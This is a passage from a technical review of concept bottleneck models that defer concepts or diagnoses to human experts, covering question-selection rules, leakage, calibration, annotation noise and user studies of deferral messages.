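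Training also rewards the members for predicting concepts differently, so some of their disagreement comes from the method and doesn't necessarily mean that the lesion is ambiguous. A 75% vote also doesn't mean a 75% probability of melanoma, so a conceptual safeguard's accuracy guarantee would apply to the slice only after someone calibrated its votes.

### Choosing questions when the answers may be wrong

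In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) study how to choose questions when the answers are unreliable. Their system queries its own concept predictor, rather than a person, one concept at a time. It stops once it has enough evidence for a diagnosis, so that a clinician has only a few findings to review. They aim to reduce how often a correct diagnosis rests on a wrong finding.

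The concept predictor marks each concept as present or absent, or leaves it blank. It runs the image through the network repeatedly with random units switched off, and leaves the concept blank if the outputs vary too much. The rule for choosing which concept to ask about allows for errors in these predictions, and uses past cases to learn which diagnoses tend to go with which predictions.

Imagine drawing two past cases at random. If both match all the answers so far but have different diagnoses, the answers have not yet told them apart. The probability of drawing such a pair is

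$$R(\mathcal H)=p(\mathcal H)^2\Big(1-\sum_y p(y\mid\mathcal H)^2\Big),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the list of answers so far, $p(\mathcal H)$ is the share of cases that match it, and the bracket is the chance that two matching cases have different diagnoses. ReCAP asks next about the concept expected to lower $R$ the most. Two small networks supply the estimates it needs, one for the predictor's next answer and one for the diagnosis given the answers so far.

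This rule can recognise findings that matter only in combination. Suppose two findings each occur independently in half of all lesions, and a lesion is a melanoma only when exactly one of them is present. Knowing either finding alone leaves the probability of melanoma at 50%, so the gain formula of Joren and colleagues gives both a gain of zero. Once the first is known, the gain of the second rises to 0.25. Under ReCAP's measure, $R$ starts at 0.5, the first answer lowers it to 0.125, and the second lowers it to zero. The weakness in the gain formula did not affect Joren and colleagues' experiments, because logistic regression cannot represent such a combination, but it would matter with a more flexible task predictor.

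The reductions in this example, 0.375 and then 0.125, also illustrate the diminishing returns behind ReCAP's guarantee. No question is expected to raise $R$, and a question's expected benefit never grows as other answers come in. For measures with these two properties, by a known theorem, a greedy strategy that always picks the best next question achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reduction possible with the same number of questions. If the best strategy lowered $R$ by 0.60 with three questions, the greedy one would lower it by at least about 0.38.

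The guarantee holds under several conditions:

- The predictor must always give the same answer about the same image.
- The rule must know the true probabilities. If its estimate of each question's benefit is off by up to ε, the bound weakens by $2k\varepsilon$ for $k$ questions.
- The system must ask exactly $k$ questions, whereas in practice it stops early.
- The best strategy in the comparison sees the same unreliable answers, not the true concepts.

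The guarantee covers only how well the answers separate cases with different diagnoses, not whether any particular finding or diagnosis is correct. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could compute the best strategy exactly on knee X-rays, where ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of that strategy's value at every budget.

ReCAP's measure also has a weakness. A feature that occurs in half of all lesions but is unrelated to melanoma also lowers $R$ from 0.5 to 0.125, because it splits the cases evenly. In simulations with eight concepts, two of them informative only together, ReCAP was 51% accurate after one question, against 62% for a rule that maximises information about the label. After two questions, ReCAP was 80% accurate, and the other rule mostly stayed below that level for the next several questions. When the combined effect of the two concepts was weak or absent, the other rule did better. After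 the last question, ReCAP removes from the explanation any finding whose removal barely changes the result, but this does not save any time a dermatologist spent providing those findings.

### Fewer findings, and fewer wrong ones

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested ReCAP on five medical datasets. The concept-error columns show the predictor's own errors before and after it withholds uncertain values. "All findings correct" is the share of test cases in which every finding in ReCAP's explanation was right.

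| Dataset | Images | Concept error before | Concept error after | Values retained | All findings correct | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | Retina | 18.32% | 10.99% | 70.36% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| BrEaST | Breast ultrasound | 23.25% | 9.60% | 59.58% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| PH2 | Skin lesions | 20.62% | 13.70% | 84.38% | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| OAI | Knee X-rays | 6.80% | 2.38% | 79.82% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
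| WBCatt | Blood cells | 8.23% | 2.74% | 75.86% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

Withholding uncertain values cut the error rate by more than half on three of the datasets, but on BrEaST it also removed two values in five. These figures imply that about 43% of the withheld values were wrong on BrEaST and about 25% on WBCatt. The withheld values are natural ones to ask a person about. On average, she would improve on the predictor if she were right about more than 57% of them on BrEaST, or more than 75% on WBCatt.

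Averaged over the datasets, ReCAP's findings were all correct in 84.7% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method. Among correct diagnoses, the share that relied on at least one wrong finding fell from 27.1% to 9.6%. ReCAP used 2.0 findings per case, compared with 4.7 for the earlier method, and its diagnoses were about two percentage points more accurate.

Much of this improvement comes from using fewer concepts. If each finding independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that every finding is right is 90% for two findings and 77% for five. In the simulations, where every concept had the same error rate, all the rules were about equally reliable when they asked the same number of questions. On the blood cells, ReCAP stayed above 90% with any number of concepts from two to ten, while the other methods generally got worse with more concepts, so there it also chose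 more reliable concepts.

Pruning also raised the share of skin lesion cases with all findings correct from 65.0% to 80.8%, but the removed findings had already influenced which questions came next. Without pruning, the average over the five datasets would be 79.5%, still well ahead of the earlier methods. The PH2 and BrEaST test sets had only about 40 and 50 images, so their individual results are rough.

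### How many questions are worth asking

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic benchmarks for CBMs in which they know every true concept and the exact rule for the label. They varied the number of questions and who answered them. They always chose concepts by how strongly each one affects the label, much as Joren and colleagues do, so their results don't compare selection rules.

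In the first benchmark, a model classifies pictures of fictional robots into two types from features such as the shape of the head. The model knew the seven concepts that determine the type. An ordinary CBM had the following accuracy:

| Source of answers | No questions | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
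| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With perfect answers, the first question brought almost all the benefit. With the simulated expert, accuracy was highest after one question and then declined. Later questions concerned concepts that mattered less or that the model already predicted fairly well, so her mistakes began to lower accuracy more than her corrections raised it. An experiment with perfect answers would not show this decline and would suggest that extra questions at worst waste time.

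The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, yet using its answers gave slightly worse results than using none. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. The CBM's own detector was also at chance on that concept, so the concept needed correcting more often than any other. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the language model's and the simulated expert's answers on knees alone, the language model's answers gained the benefit that the expert's had provided, and the expert's lost it.

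Asking questions can also reduce accuracy when the concepts are unreliable. When a vision model rather than a person had labelled the training concepts, the CBM's accuracy fell even with perfect answers, from 71.9% to 60.8% after at most one question and to 53.6% after all of them. Accuracy fell because any correction erased leaked information.

The second benchmark counts the work that questions cost. A model checks completed Sudoku boards, with a concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and has to be right on 99% of the boards it decides. The work saved is its coverage minus the average share of the 27 concepts that a person verifies:

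$$\text{work saved}=\text{coverage}-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{concepts verified}}{m}\right].$$

On clear images, an ordinary CBM decided 79.8% of the boards alone. With up to three concepts checked on each remaining board, it decided 84.0% and saved 81.9% of the work. With every concept checked on those boards, it decided 88.5%, but the work saved fell to 74.5%. These averages vary widely between training runs, and for this model the differences may be due to chance. The small gain from up to three checks was statistically significant for two of the other three concept-based architectures.

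The 27 concepts fully determine whether a board is valid, but the classifier often still deferred after a person had verified all of them. For three of the four architectures, between 38% and 49% of the deferred boards stayed deferred, because the learned label predictor still had low confidence on boards with only a few violations. A clinic might see the same pattern if its task predictor was trained on few cases with a certain combination of findings, and asking the dermatologist more questions would not fix it.

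### Safeguards and learned deferral compared

Unlike a Deferring CBM, conceptual safeguards never refer a concept to the dermatologist if it cannot affect the diagnosis. They also don't need a record of the dermatologist's past answers, so a hospital could start using them with only annotated images. But they refer no concepts when the label is already certain, so a wrong concept can remain in the record of a confident diagnosis. A Deferring CBM could still pass that concept to the dermatologist.

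The gain formula treats the answer as the truth, and this can put the questions in the wrong order. Suppose the dermatologist is right about a concept with probability $r$, whether or not it is present, and the model combines her answer with its own probability instead of simply replacing it. The factor $q(1-q)$ in the gain then becomes

$$\frac{\big[q(1-q)(2r-1)\big]^2}{a(1-a)},\qquad a=qr+(1-q)(1-r),$$

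where $a$ is the chance that she answers "present". For a perfect expert this is $q(1-q)$ again, and for one who guesses it is zero, as it should have been for the language model and the robots' knees.

In the worked example, suppose the expert is right about vessels 80% of the time and about dots 95% of the time. The gain for vessels then falls from 0.057 to 0.018 and the gain for dots from 0.030 to 0.024, so the model should ask about the dots first. This correction needs only one accuracy figure per concept. A hospital could estimate these figures from far fewer answers than a Deferring CBM needs to learn how her accuracy varies from image to image, but the correction would not account for the photographs on which she does unusually badly.

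## What a deferred concept tells the expert

Pugnana and colleagues discuss a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass. Their Deferring CBM, trained with λ = 0.1, predicted 107 of the 112 concepts itself and deferred the other five to the simulated expert. Some of these five were hard to judge from the picture because grass covers part of the underparts, the bill is not clearly cone-shaped, and the bird's pose hides almost all of its back.

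The label classifier predicted the wrong species from the model's own concept values. It predicted the right one when the expert's answers replaced the model's values for the five deferred concepts, and it was more confident of that species when given the true values of all 112 concepts. Because the comparison swaps all five answers at once, it doesn't show which of them were needed to correct the prediction. The answer about the bill might have been enough, for example. Five concepts allow only 32 combinations of the model's values and the expert's, so a developer could run them all and report the smallest set of expert answers that corrects the prediction.

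Pugnana and colleagues present this example when asking whether concepts can explain why a model defers the label, but here the model predicted the species itself. Their appendix has four more photographs, including the two with hidden features for which they argue that deferring the label can be right. That argument is based on people looking at the photographs, and the examples don't show which concept values gave ⊥ the highest score.

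Poor visibility doesn't fully explain the concept deferrals either. Grass that hides the underparts from the model also hides them from the expert, and the model should defer only where the expert's accuracy exceeds its own by more than λ.

### Four reasons to ask about the vessels

A message such as "please check the vessels" could have four different reasons behind it:

- The model is unsure whether the vessels are irregular.
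- The dermatologist is likely to judge them better than the model.
- Her answer could change the diagnosis.
- The named concepts cannot settle the diagnosis. In this case the message asks the wrong question, and she should diagnose the lesion from the image.

A Deferring CBM defers a concept because of the expert's advantage, which is different from the model's uncertainty. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right about a concept and $q$ the dermatologist's. At λ = 0.05, two concepts might look like this:

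| Concept | $p$ | $q$ | $q-\lambda$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular vessels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | The model keeps it |
| Pigmented | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | The model defers it |

The explanation "deferred because uncertain" would misdescribe both decisions. The model is close to guessing about the vessels, but it keeps its own prediction because the dermatologist would be guessing too. It is fairly confident about pigment but defers because, over 100 such lesions, her answers would prevent nine errors, and the penalty for asking her is equivalent to five. A rule that deferred every concept with less than 80% confidence would defer the vessels and keep the model's prediction for pigment.

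The concept the model keeps also needs an explanation. The finished record will list a value for the vessels alongside far more reliable values, and a colleague reading it later will have no reason to doubt one more than another. A display could mark the value as uncertain and suggest taking a better photograph, since a second look at the same photograph is unlikely to help.

Neither decision takes the diagnosis into account, so the model asks about pigment even though the answer cannot change the invented melanoma score.

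An accurate message should therefore give the reason that the system's rule actually used:

| Reason | Rule for asking | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain concept | $p$ is below a threshold | "The model is 55% sure that the vessels are irregular." |
| Better expert | $q-\lambda>p$ | "On lesions like this, you have judged pigment correctly about 99% of the time and the model about 90%." |
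| Effect on the diagnosis | The gain is high | "The probability of melanoma is 55%. It would be about 71% with irregular vessels and 19% without them." |
| Label deferral | ⊥ has the highest score for the label | "On lesions with these findings, your diagnoses have been right more often than the model's." |

The wording for a label deferral leaves out the claim that the concepts are not enough to determine the diagnosis, because the deferral rule doesn't establish this. The label classifier may have learned too little from a rare combination of findings. To justify the claim, a developer would have to check that lesions with the same true concept values include both melanomas and harmless moles.

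A clinic could also have the model defer a question only when the expert has a sufficient advantage and her answer could change the diagnosis. The model would then no longer defer the question about pigment, and each remaining message could truthfully include both reasons.

Even a message that matches the rule can mislead the expert, because the rule depends on learned concept values and estimated accuracies. Either can be wrong in ways the expert can't tell from the concept's name.

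### Leakage and answers that change nothing

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's predicted value carries information about the label that the true concept would not. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about other concepts. With either kind, a question put to the expert corresponds less closely to the concept it names. If the value for "irregular vessels" also reflects the size of the lesion, the model may be uncertain about the vessels because the size is unusual. The dermatologist then finds nothing difficult about the vessels and wonders why the concept was deferred.

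Independent training limits the damage to the label in a Deferring CBM, but each concept classifier still takes a representation of the whole image as input. Training rewards correct answers regardless of which part of the image they came from.

Leakage is hard to detect because it need not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. A simple classifier using only the true values of these concepts should predict the label badly. If it does much better with the model's predicted values, those values contain information about the label beyond the concepts themselves. For example, if the true values of three nearly irrelevant skin features give 55% accuracy on melanoma and the predicted values give 75%, the 20-point gap is a sign of leakage. The test adds concepts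 one at a time, from the least to the most correlated, and averages the gaps.

Some models can also get from the image to the label without using the concepts. The expert's answer may then have little effect, even though the message implies that it matters. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) examines this by replacing predicted concepts with correct and incorrect values. A model that depends on its concepts should improve with correct values and get worse with incorrect ones. On bird photographs, correct values helped an ordinary CBM more than a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and so leaves more room for other information. The paper treats the effect of these replacements as a measure of responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

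Skirzyński and colleagues found an extreme case in a probabilistic CBM. When an expert says whether a concept is present, this model replaces its image-based representation of the concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits the two vectors to the model's own concept detector. If the detector cannot recognise the concept, the vectors come out nearly identical, so the expert's answer hardly affects the label even though it is most needed there.

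Before deployment, a developer can test for this by setting each concept to 0 and then to 1 on held-out images and recording how often the label changes. Some concepts are expected to have little influence. But if a concept that should matter never changes the label, the clinic should repair the model before asking the expert about that concept.

### Overconfident estimates

A message that compares the dermatologist with the model relies on estimates of how accurate each one is. If the model overestimates its own accuracy, it keeps concepts it should defer. The dermatologist gets no message about those concepts, and so has no chance to notice the mistake.

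The message can instead be false if the model misestimates her accuracy. If the model is right 85% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, but the model estimates her accuracy at 95%, it will defer to her, and the message will falsely indicate that she does better than the model on such lesions.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that numerous studies have found classifiers to be overconfident. The usual explanation is that large models memorise their training data, but the review also describes work showing that some classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. Models built to represent uncertainty can be overconfident too. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), a probabilistic CBM often assigned low uncertainty to unclear concepts in randomly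 sampled test images. A model trained with the paper's own loss, designed for mislabelled concepts, tended to assign higher uncertainty to the same unclear concepts. These examples don't establish how often the problem occurs.

A hospital can check the estimates on lesions kept out of training. For each concept, it would group the lesions by the model's estimated accuracy and count how often the model was right in each group, then do the same for the dermatologist. If the estimates are too high, the hospital can rescale them and apply the margin rule to the corrected figures. The check needs enough cases of each concept, so it will be least reliable for rare vessel patterns.

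### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts usually occur together, an answer about one is also evidence about the other. Suppose that, in a certain group of lesions, dots and irregular vessels always appear together or not at all, and that each has a 50% chance of being present. With the invented melanoma score, a system that treats the concepts as independent would predict the following effects of an answer about the vessels:

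| Answer about vessels | Melanoma, concepts treated as independent | Melanoma, dots always match vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 84% | 95% |
| Absent | 31% | 12% |

A message based on the figures in the middle column would understate the question's importance. The system might also ask about the dots afterwards, although the dermatologist has in effect already answered.

When concepts are correlated, an expert may need to correct several of them. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that address this by modelling the dependence between concepts. The stochastic CBM, for example, represents the correlations with a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, so that one answer from the expert can also update related concepts.

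This helps only if the correlation from training still holds in the clinic. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Every odd digit was green in the training images, but every even digit was green in the test images. All the models' concept encoders learned the accidental link and failed when it reversed. Correcting the predicted colour helped none of the models. Correcting the predicted number helped the paper's own model most, raising its accuracy to about 90%, because its causal structure keeps colour from affecting the odd-or-even prediction. The other models still used colour as a shortcut after the correction.

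A dermatologist could face the same problem if irregular vessels nearly always appeared with dots in the training images. The vessel classifier might then respond mainly to the dots. On a lesion with dots but ordinary vessels, it would wrongly predict irregular vessels with high confidence, so it would not defer to her. A method that updates related concepts would make this worse by inferring irregular vessels from her correct answer about the dots. Testing on lesions with only one of the two features would reveal the fault, and training on more such lesions could reduce it.

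Correlation also affects what "would change the diagnosis" means. Koh and colleagues emphasise that an intervention changes a concept's value in the model, not in reality. If swelling usually accompanies severe arthritis, entering "swollen" may raise the predicted grade of a knee, but treating the swelling wouldn't necessarily cure the arthritis.

### Errors in the training annotations

Park and colleagues measured how mistakes in the training data affect concept predictions and the value of later corrections. They flipped each concept label in the bird data with a fixed probability and corrupted the species labels at the same rate. The errors in the concepts did most of the damage, since corrupting them alone lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both. The table gives their results on the test images:

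| Noise in training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The errors were spread unevenly across concepts, which the average concept accuracy doesn't show. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. At 20% noise, the model's accuracy was 66% on susceptible concepts and 99% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, all five of the concepts with the most influence on the label were susceptible.

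The last column shows that correcting concepts cannot fully undo the effects of noisy training data. At 40% noise, even with correct values for all 112 concepts, the model was well below the accuracy of an uncorrected model trained on clean data. The noise had also damaged the label predictor. For Le Conte's sparrow, the weight of "grey back", normally one of the most informative concepts, fell to almost zero, while irrelevant concepts gained influence. A birdwatcher's confirmation of the grey back would therefore barely change the prediction. Models trained on clean data tolerated a few deliberately wrong concept values, but models trained on noisy data lost noticeably more accuracy.

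Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. The second is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, since more susceptible concepts tend to be more uncertain. Without sharpness-aware training, correcting ten random concepts raised accuracy to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%. Combining the two remedies gave 85.1%. At 40% noise, the same combination with ten corrections reached only 12.4%, so a hospital with very poor annotations would have to annotate the images again.

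These corrections came from the dataset, not from people, and the noise was random. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images, and several may share the same misunderstanding. Park and colleagues also tried noise that changed concepts only on images whose species label was also wrong, and uncertainty still correlated with susceptibility among the susceptible concepts.

Annotation errors also distort the comparison between the expert and the model. If a fraction γ of a yes-or-no concept's supposedly true values are wrong at random, a real accuracy of $a$ appears in the data as

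$$\gamma+(1-2\gamma)\,a.$$

Suppose the dermatologist is right 95% of the time and the model 85%. With 30% noise, their measured accuracies are 68% and 64%. Her advantage shrinks from ten points to four, so at λ = 0.05 the model will stop deferring to her. If the annotators shared a systematic mistake, the result could be worse, because the model could learn to repeat it and appear more accurate than a dermatologist who was right.

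Besides having a panel of specialists set the true values, a hospital can recheck cases where the expert and the recorded value disagree. It would also have to recheck some cases where they agree, because otherwise every correction to the record would favour the expert.

### Features that nobody can see

The errors in the bird dataset are more systematic. Because individual annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concept values. If most annotated birds of a species have a yellow belly, the recorded value is "yellow belly" even for a photograph in which a branch hides the belly.

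A classifier can get such a concept right by recognising the species from the rest of the bird and predicting the belly colour that goes with it. Pugnana and colleagues used the same 112 concepts, and their set-up makes this easier because they trained the image network to recognise species before freezing it. Their model may therefore defer the colour of a hidden belly because it is uncertain about the species.

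The question is also ambiguous to the expert. A birdwatcher who knows the species could give the recorded answer from memory, but then she already knows the label, and the model could defer to her on that instead. If she answers from what she can see and the belly is hidden, she has to guess, because the model accepts only "present" or "absent".

In a medical application, species-level annotation would give every melanoma the features of a typical melanoma. This would make the concepts look far more informative than they are, because the value for "irregular vessels" would repeat the diagnosis.

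The remedy is to annotate each image separately and to allow "not visible" as an answer, both in training and when the model defers to an expert. The system could then average over the possible values of the hidden concept or request another photograph. A developer can also cover the relevant part of the image and check whether the concept prediction changes. If the model predicts a yellow belly just as confidently after the developer blacks out the belly, the prediction comes from the rest of the picture.

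### Explaining a refusal by what would have to change

Research on abstaining classifiers offers another way to explain why a model declined to predict. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, look for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a prediction. If $r(x)$ is the model's certainty about an input $x$ and θ is the certainty it requires, the explanation is the solution of

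$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x')\ge\theta.$$

The aim is to minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the features. This favours explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

Artelt and colleagues studied classifiers that compare a case with learned typical cases, called prototypes. One of their measures of certainty uses the squared distances to the nearest prototype and to the nearest prototype of another class, and divides the difference between them by their sum. Suppose a blood value is typically 2 in healthy people and 8 in patients, and someone has a value of 4.5. The squared distances are 6.25 and 12.25, so the certainty is 6/18.5, or about 0.32. If the classifier requires 0.5, it abstains. The explanation is that it would have predicted "healthy" if the value had been about 4.2.

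The same idea could explain a label deferral in terms of concepts, which the sparrow example doesn't do. In the invented linear classifier from earlier, a dotted lesion without irregular vessels scores 0 for each diagnosis and 1 for ⊥, so the model defers. Changing one concept is enough to end the deferral, and there are two ways to do it:

- If the lesion also had irregular vessels, the model would diagnose melanoma.
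- If the lesion had no dots, the model would predict "not melanoma".

These are more useful to a dermatologist than a list of findings because they identify the two observations worth rechecking and show that those observations support opposite diagnoses. If both observations turn out to be correct, she has to diagnose the case from something else in the image.

As the example shows, several explanations may be equally valid, and Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear how many to show. The smallest change may also produce an impossible combination of concepts, such as a pigment network that is both typical and atypical, so a system should search only among combinations that can occur.

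*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the approach to any classifier by fitting a simple approximation to the model's behaviour near the case. Its counterfactual explanations were short but identified fewer of the relevant features, and the paper leaves open whether people find them useful. *Even if* (2022) uses semifactual explanations, which describe a change that would make no difference. For the dotted lesion, one example is that the model would have deferred even if the lesion had been pigmented. This could save a dermatologist from checking pigment to try to resolve the case.

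*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a prototype, which is a list of zeros and ones for the concepts that a typical member should have. The model adds up the differences between this list and the predicted concept values and chooses the class with the smallest total. In the paper's example with eight concepts, the total is 1.4, of which 0.5 comes from one concept that should be absent but has a score of 0.5. These differences show exactly how much each concept adds to the model's uncertainty.

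The model refuses to predict when no class is close enough. Zhang and colleagues set the limit with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out cases to choose a distance within which the true class should fall 95% of the time. On the bird data, the model refused 53.3% of the images. The true species was in 95.0% of its prediction sets, but this figure must leave out the refusals, because a refusal is an empty set and cannot contain the true species. The sets therefore contained the true species for at most 46.7% of all images, so the intended 95% guarantee did not hold on these data. The guarantee requires that the held-out cases resemble the test cases, and Zhang and colleagues note that the model did much worse on the test images than on the training images.

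For wrong predictions, Zhang and colleagues also search for concept changes that would produce the right class. They change the concept that differs most from the right class's prototype, recompute the label, and repeat until the label is right. This greedy search does not always find the minimal set of changes, although they describe its result that way. Suppose the right class requires two concepts, a rival class requires only the first, and the predicted values are 0.1 and 0.4. The search changes the first concept, but the label stays wrong because the distance to both classes falls by the same amount. It then changes the second concept, which would have corrected the label without the first change.

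This method suits a developer studying known errors. It needs the right class in advance, so it cannot produce a message about a new patient. It also replaces concept values with those of a typical case rather than those present in the image. To turn a missed melanoma into a correct diagnosis, it might add streaks that the lesion doesn't have.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that withholds a prediction when it cannot explain it well, even if the prediction has high confidence. The system learns from people's judgements of explanations and from automatic checks, such as whether an explanation reflects the features the model used. It doesn't explain why it withholds a prediction. A clinic could adapt the approach to deferral messages by still sending the question about the vessels but omitting any reason that failed the checks.

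## Whether concept explanations and questions improve human decisions

A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to three groups and show them all the same lesions. The first group would diagnose them with no message from a model. The second would be told only that the model defers the lesion to them. The third would be asked about a named concept, such as whether the vessels are irregular. Researchers would compare how often each group's final diagnoses were right and how long they took. If the third group did no better than the second, naming the concept would have had no practical benefit, even if it helped explain the model.

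As of October 2026, there seems to be no published trial of this kind. In some existing experiments, people learned that a model had deferred, but the message named no concept. In others, people could see or change a model's concepts, but the model did not pick one for them to check.

### Being told that a model defers

The closest experiment is in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions based on real hospital records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. A model scored each condition separately, so it could show some scores and defer on others, much as a Deferring CBM predicts some concepts and defers on the rest.

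Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the potentially harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you". They used the true diagnoses to pick these scores, about 90% of which were wrong. The table gives the clinicians' treatment decisions on the affected conditions:

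| | No model | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores replaced by a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily, out of those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, out of those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Replacing the wrong scores with a deferral eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but not the extra missed treatment. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily.

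The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians always assessed patients without the model first, so tiredness may have contributed to both changes. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups with the model fairer, but the paper's main results include no significance test for their five-point difference. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not explain the smaller rise.

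If dermatologists react the same way, a question about irregular vessels could make them answer "absent" more often. A Deferring CBM trained on answers they gave without such a message would then overestimate their accuracy and defer to them too often. A hospital should therefore show dermatologists the message that clinicians will later see when it collects the training answers.

A deferral message can also help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 images, all of which a model had deferred. The researchers varied at random whether the participant learned of the deferral and whether the model's prediction was visible:

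| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

Based on the averages in the paper, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by about three points, while showing the prediction lowered it by more than two. Participants told of the deferral may have expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Seeing the model's prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers.

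Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right on half of them. Across all the deferred images in their test data, it was right on 57.7%. If correct predictions helped and wrong ones hurt as much as they did in the study, showing predictions on all of those images would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The harm therefore depends on which cases the model defers. Participants also followed the predictions more when they were less confident in their own answers, and deferral tends to select cases people will be unsure about.

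The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In the Serengeti experiment, each image came with only one question, and the model deferred on it, whereas the clinicians saw a deferral for one condition next to scores for the others. A Deferring CBM that displayed its other concept values next to the question would put clinicians in a similar position. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts, although two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew the model had deferred.

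The Serengeti result favours hiding the model's answer to a concept question until the dermatologist has given hers. A message such as "The model is 55% sure that the vessels are irregular" accurately describes the model's uncertainty about the concept, but it also reveals which answer the model rates as more likely. Hiding the answer may not always be best, since Sun and colleagues found that a model's answers helped radiologists on some chest X-ray findings but not on others.

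### Seeing the model's concepts

Bogani and colleagues compared four levels of support in two experiments with a total of 705 participants. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the researchers selected them so that the model was right on eight. The CBMs used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Participants had the following accuracy:

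| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy on the emails, but only the two with concepts did so on the birds. The groups with concepts were not significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either experiment, so these results don't establish that concepts are better than a label alone. People with concepts scored only two or three points higher than the 80% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

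Support can also lead people to repeat the model's mistakes. When the email model gave the wrong label, participants who saw only that label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68%. The concepts probably gave them a reason to doubt the label. The bird task showed no such benefit. The reported averages imply that, when the bird model was wrong, accuracy was about 69% with no support, 55% with the label, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with changeable ones. Rounding could shift some of these figures by several points, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences on these items. If the drop from 55% to 50% is real, a list of plausible concepts may have made the wrong label more convincing.

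*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 104 people played Blackjack with move recommendations from a CBM whose concepts described the cards on the table. The eight groups of players differed in the accuracy of the model and the kind of explanation. Displaying the concepts raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one.

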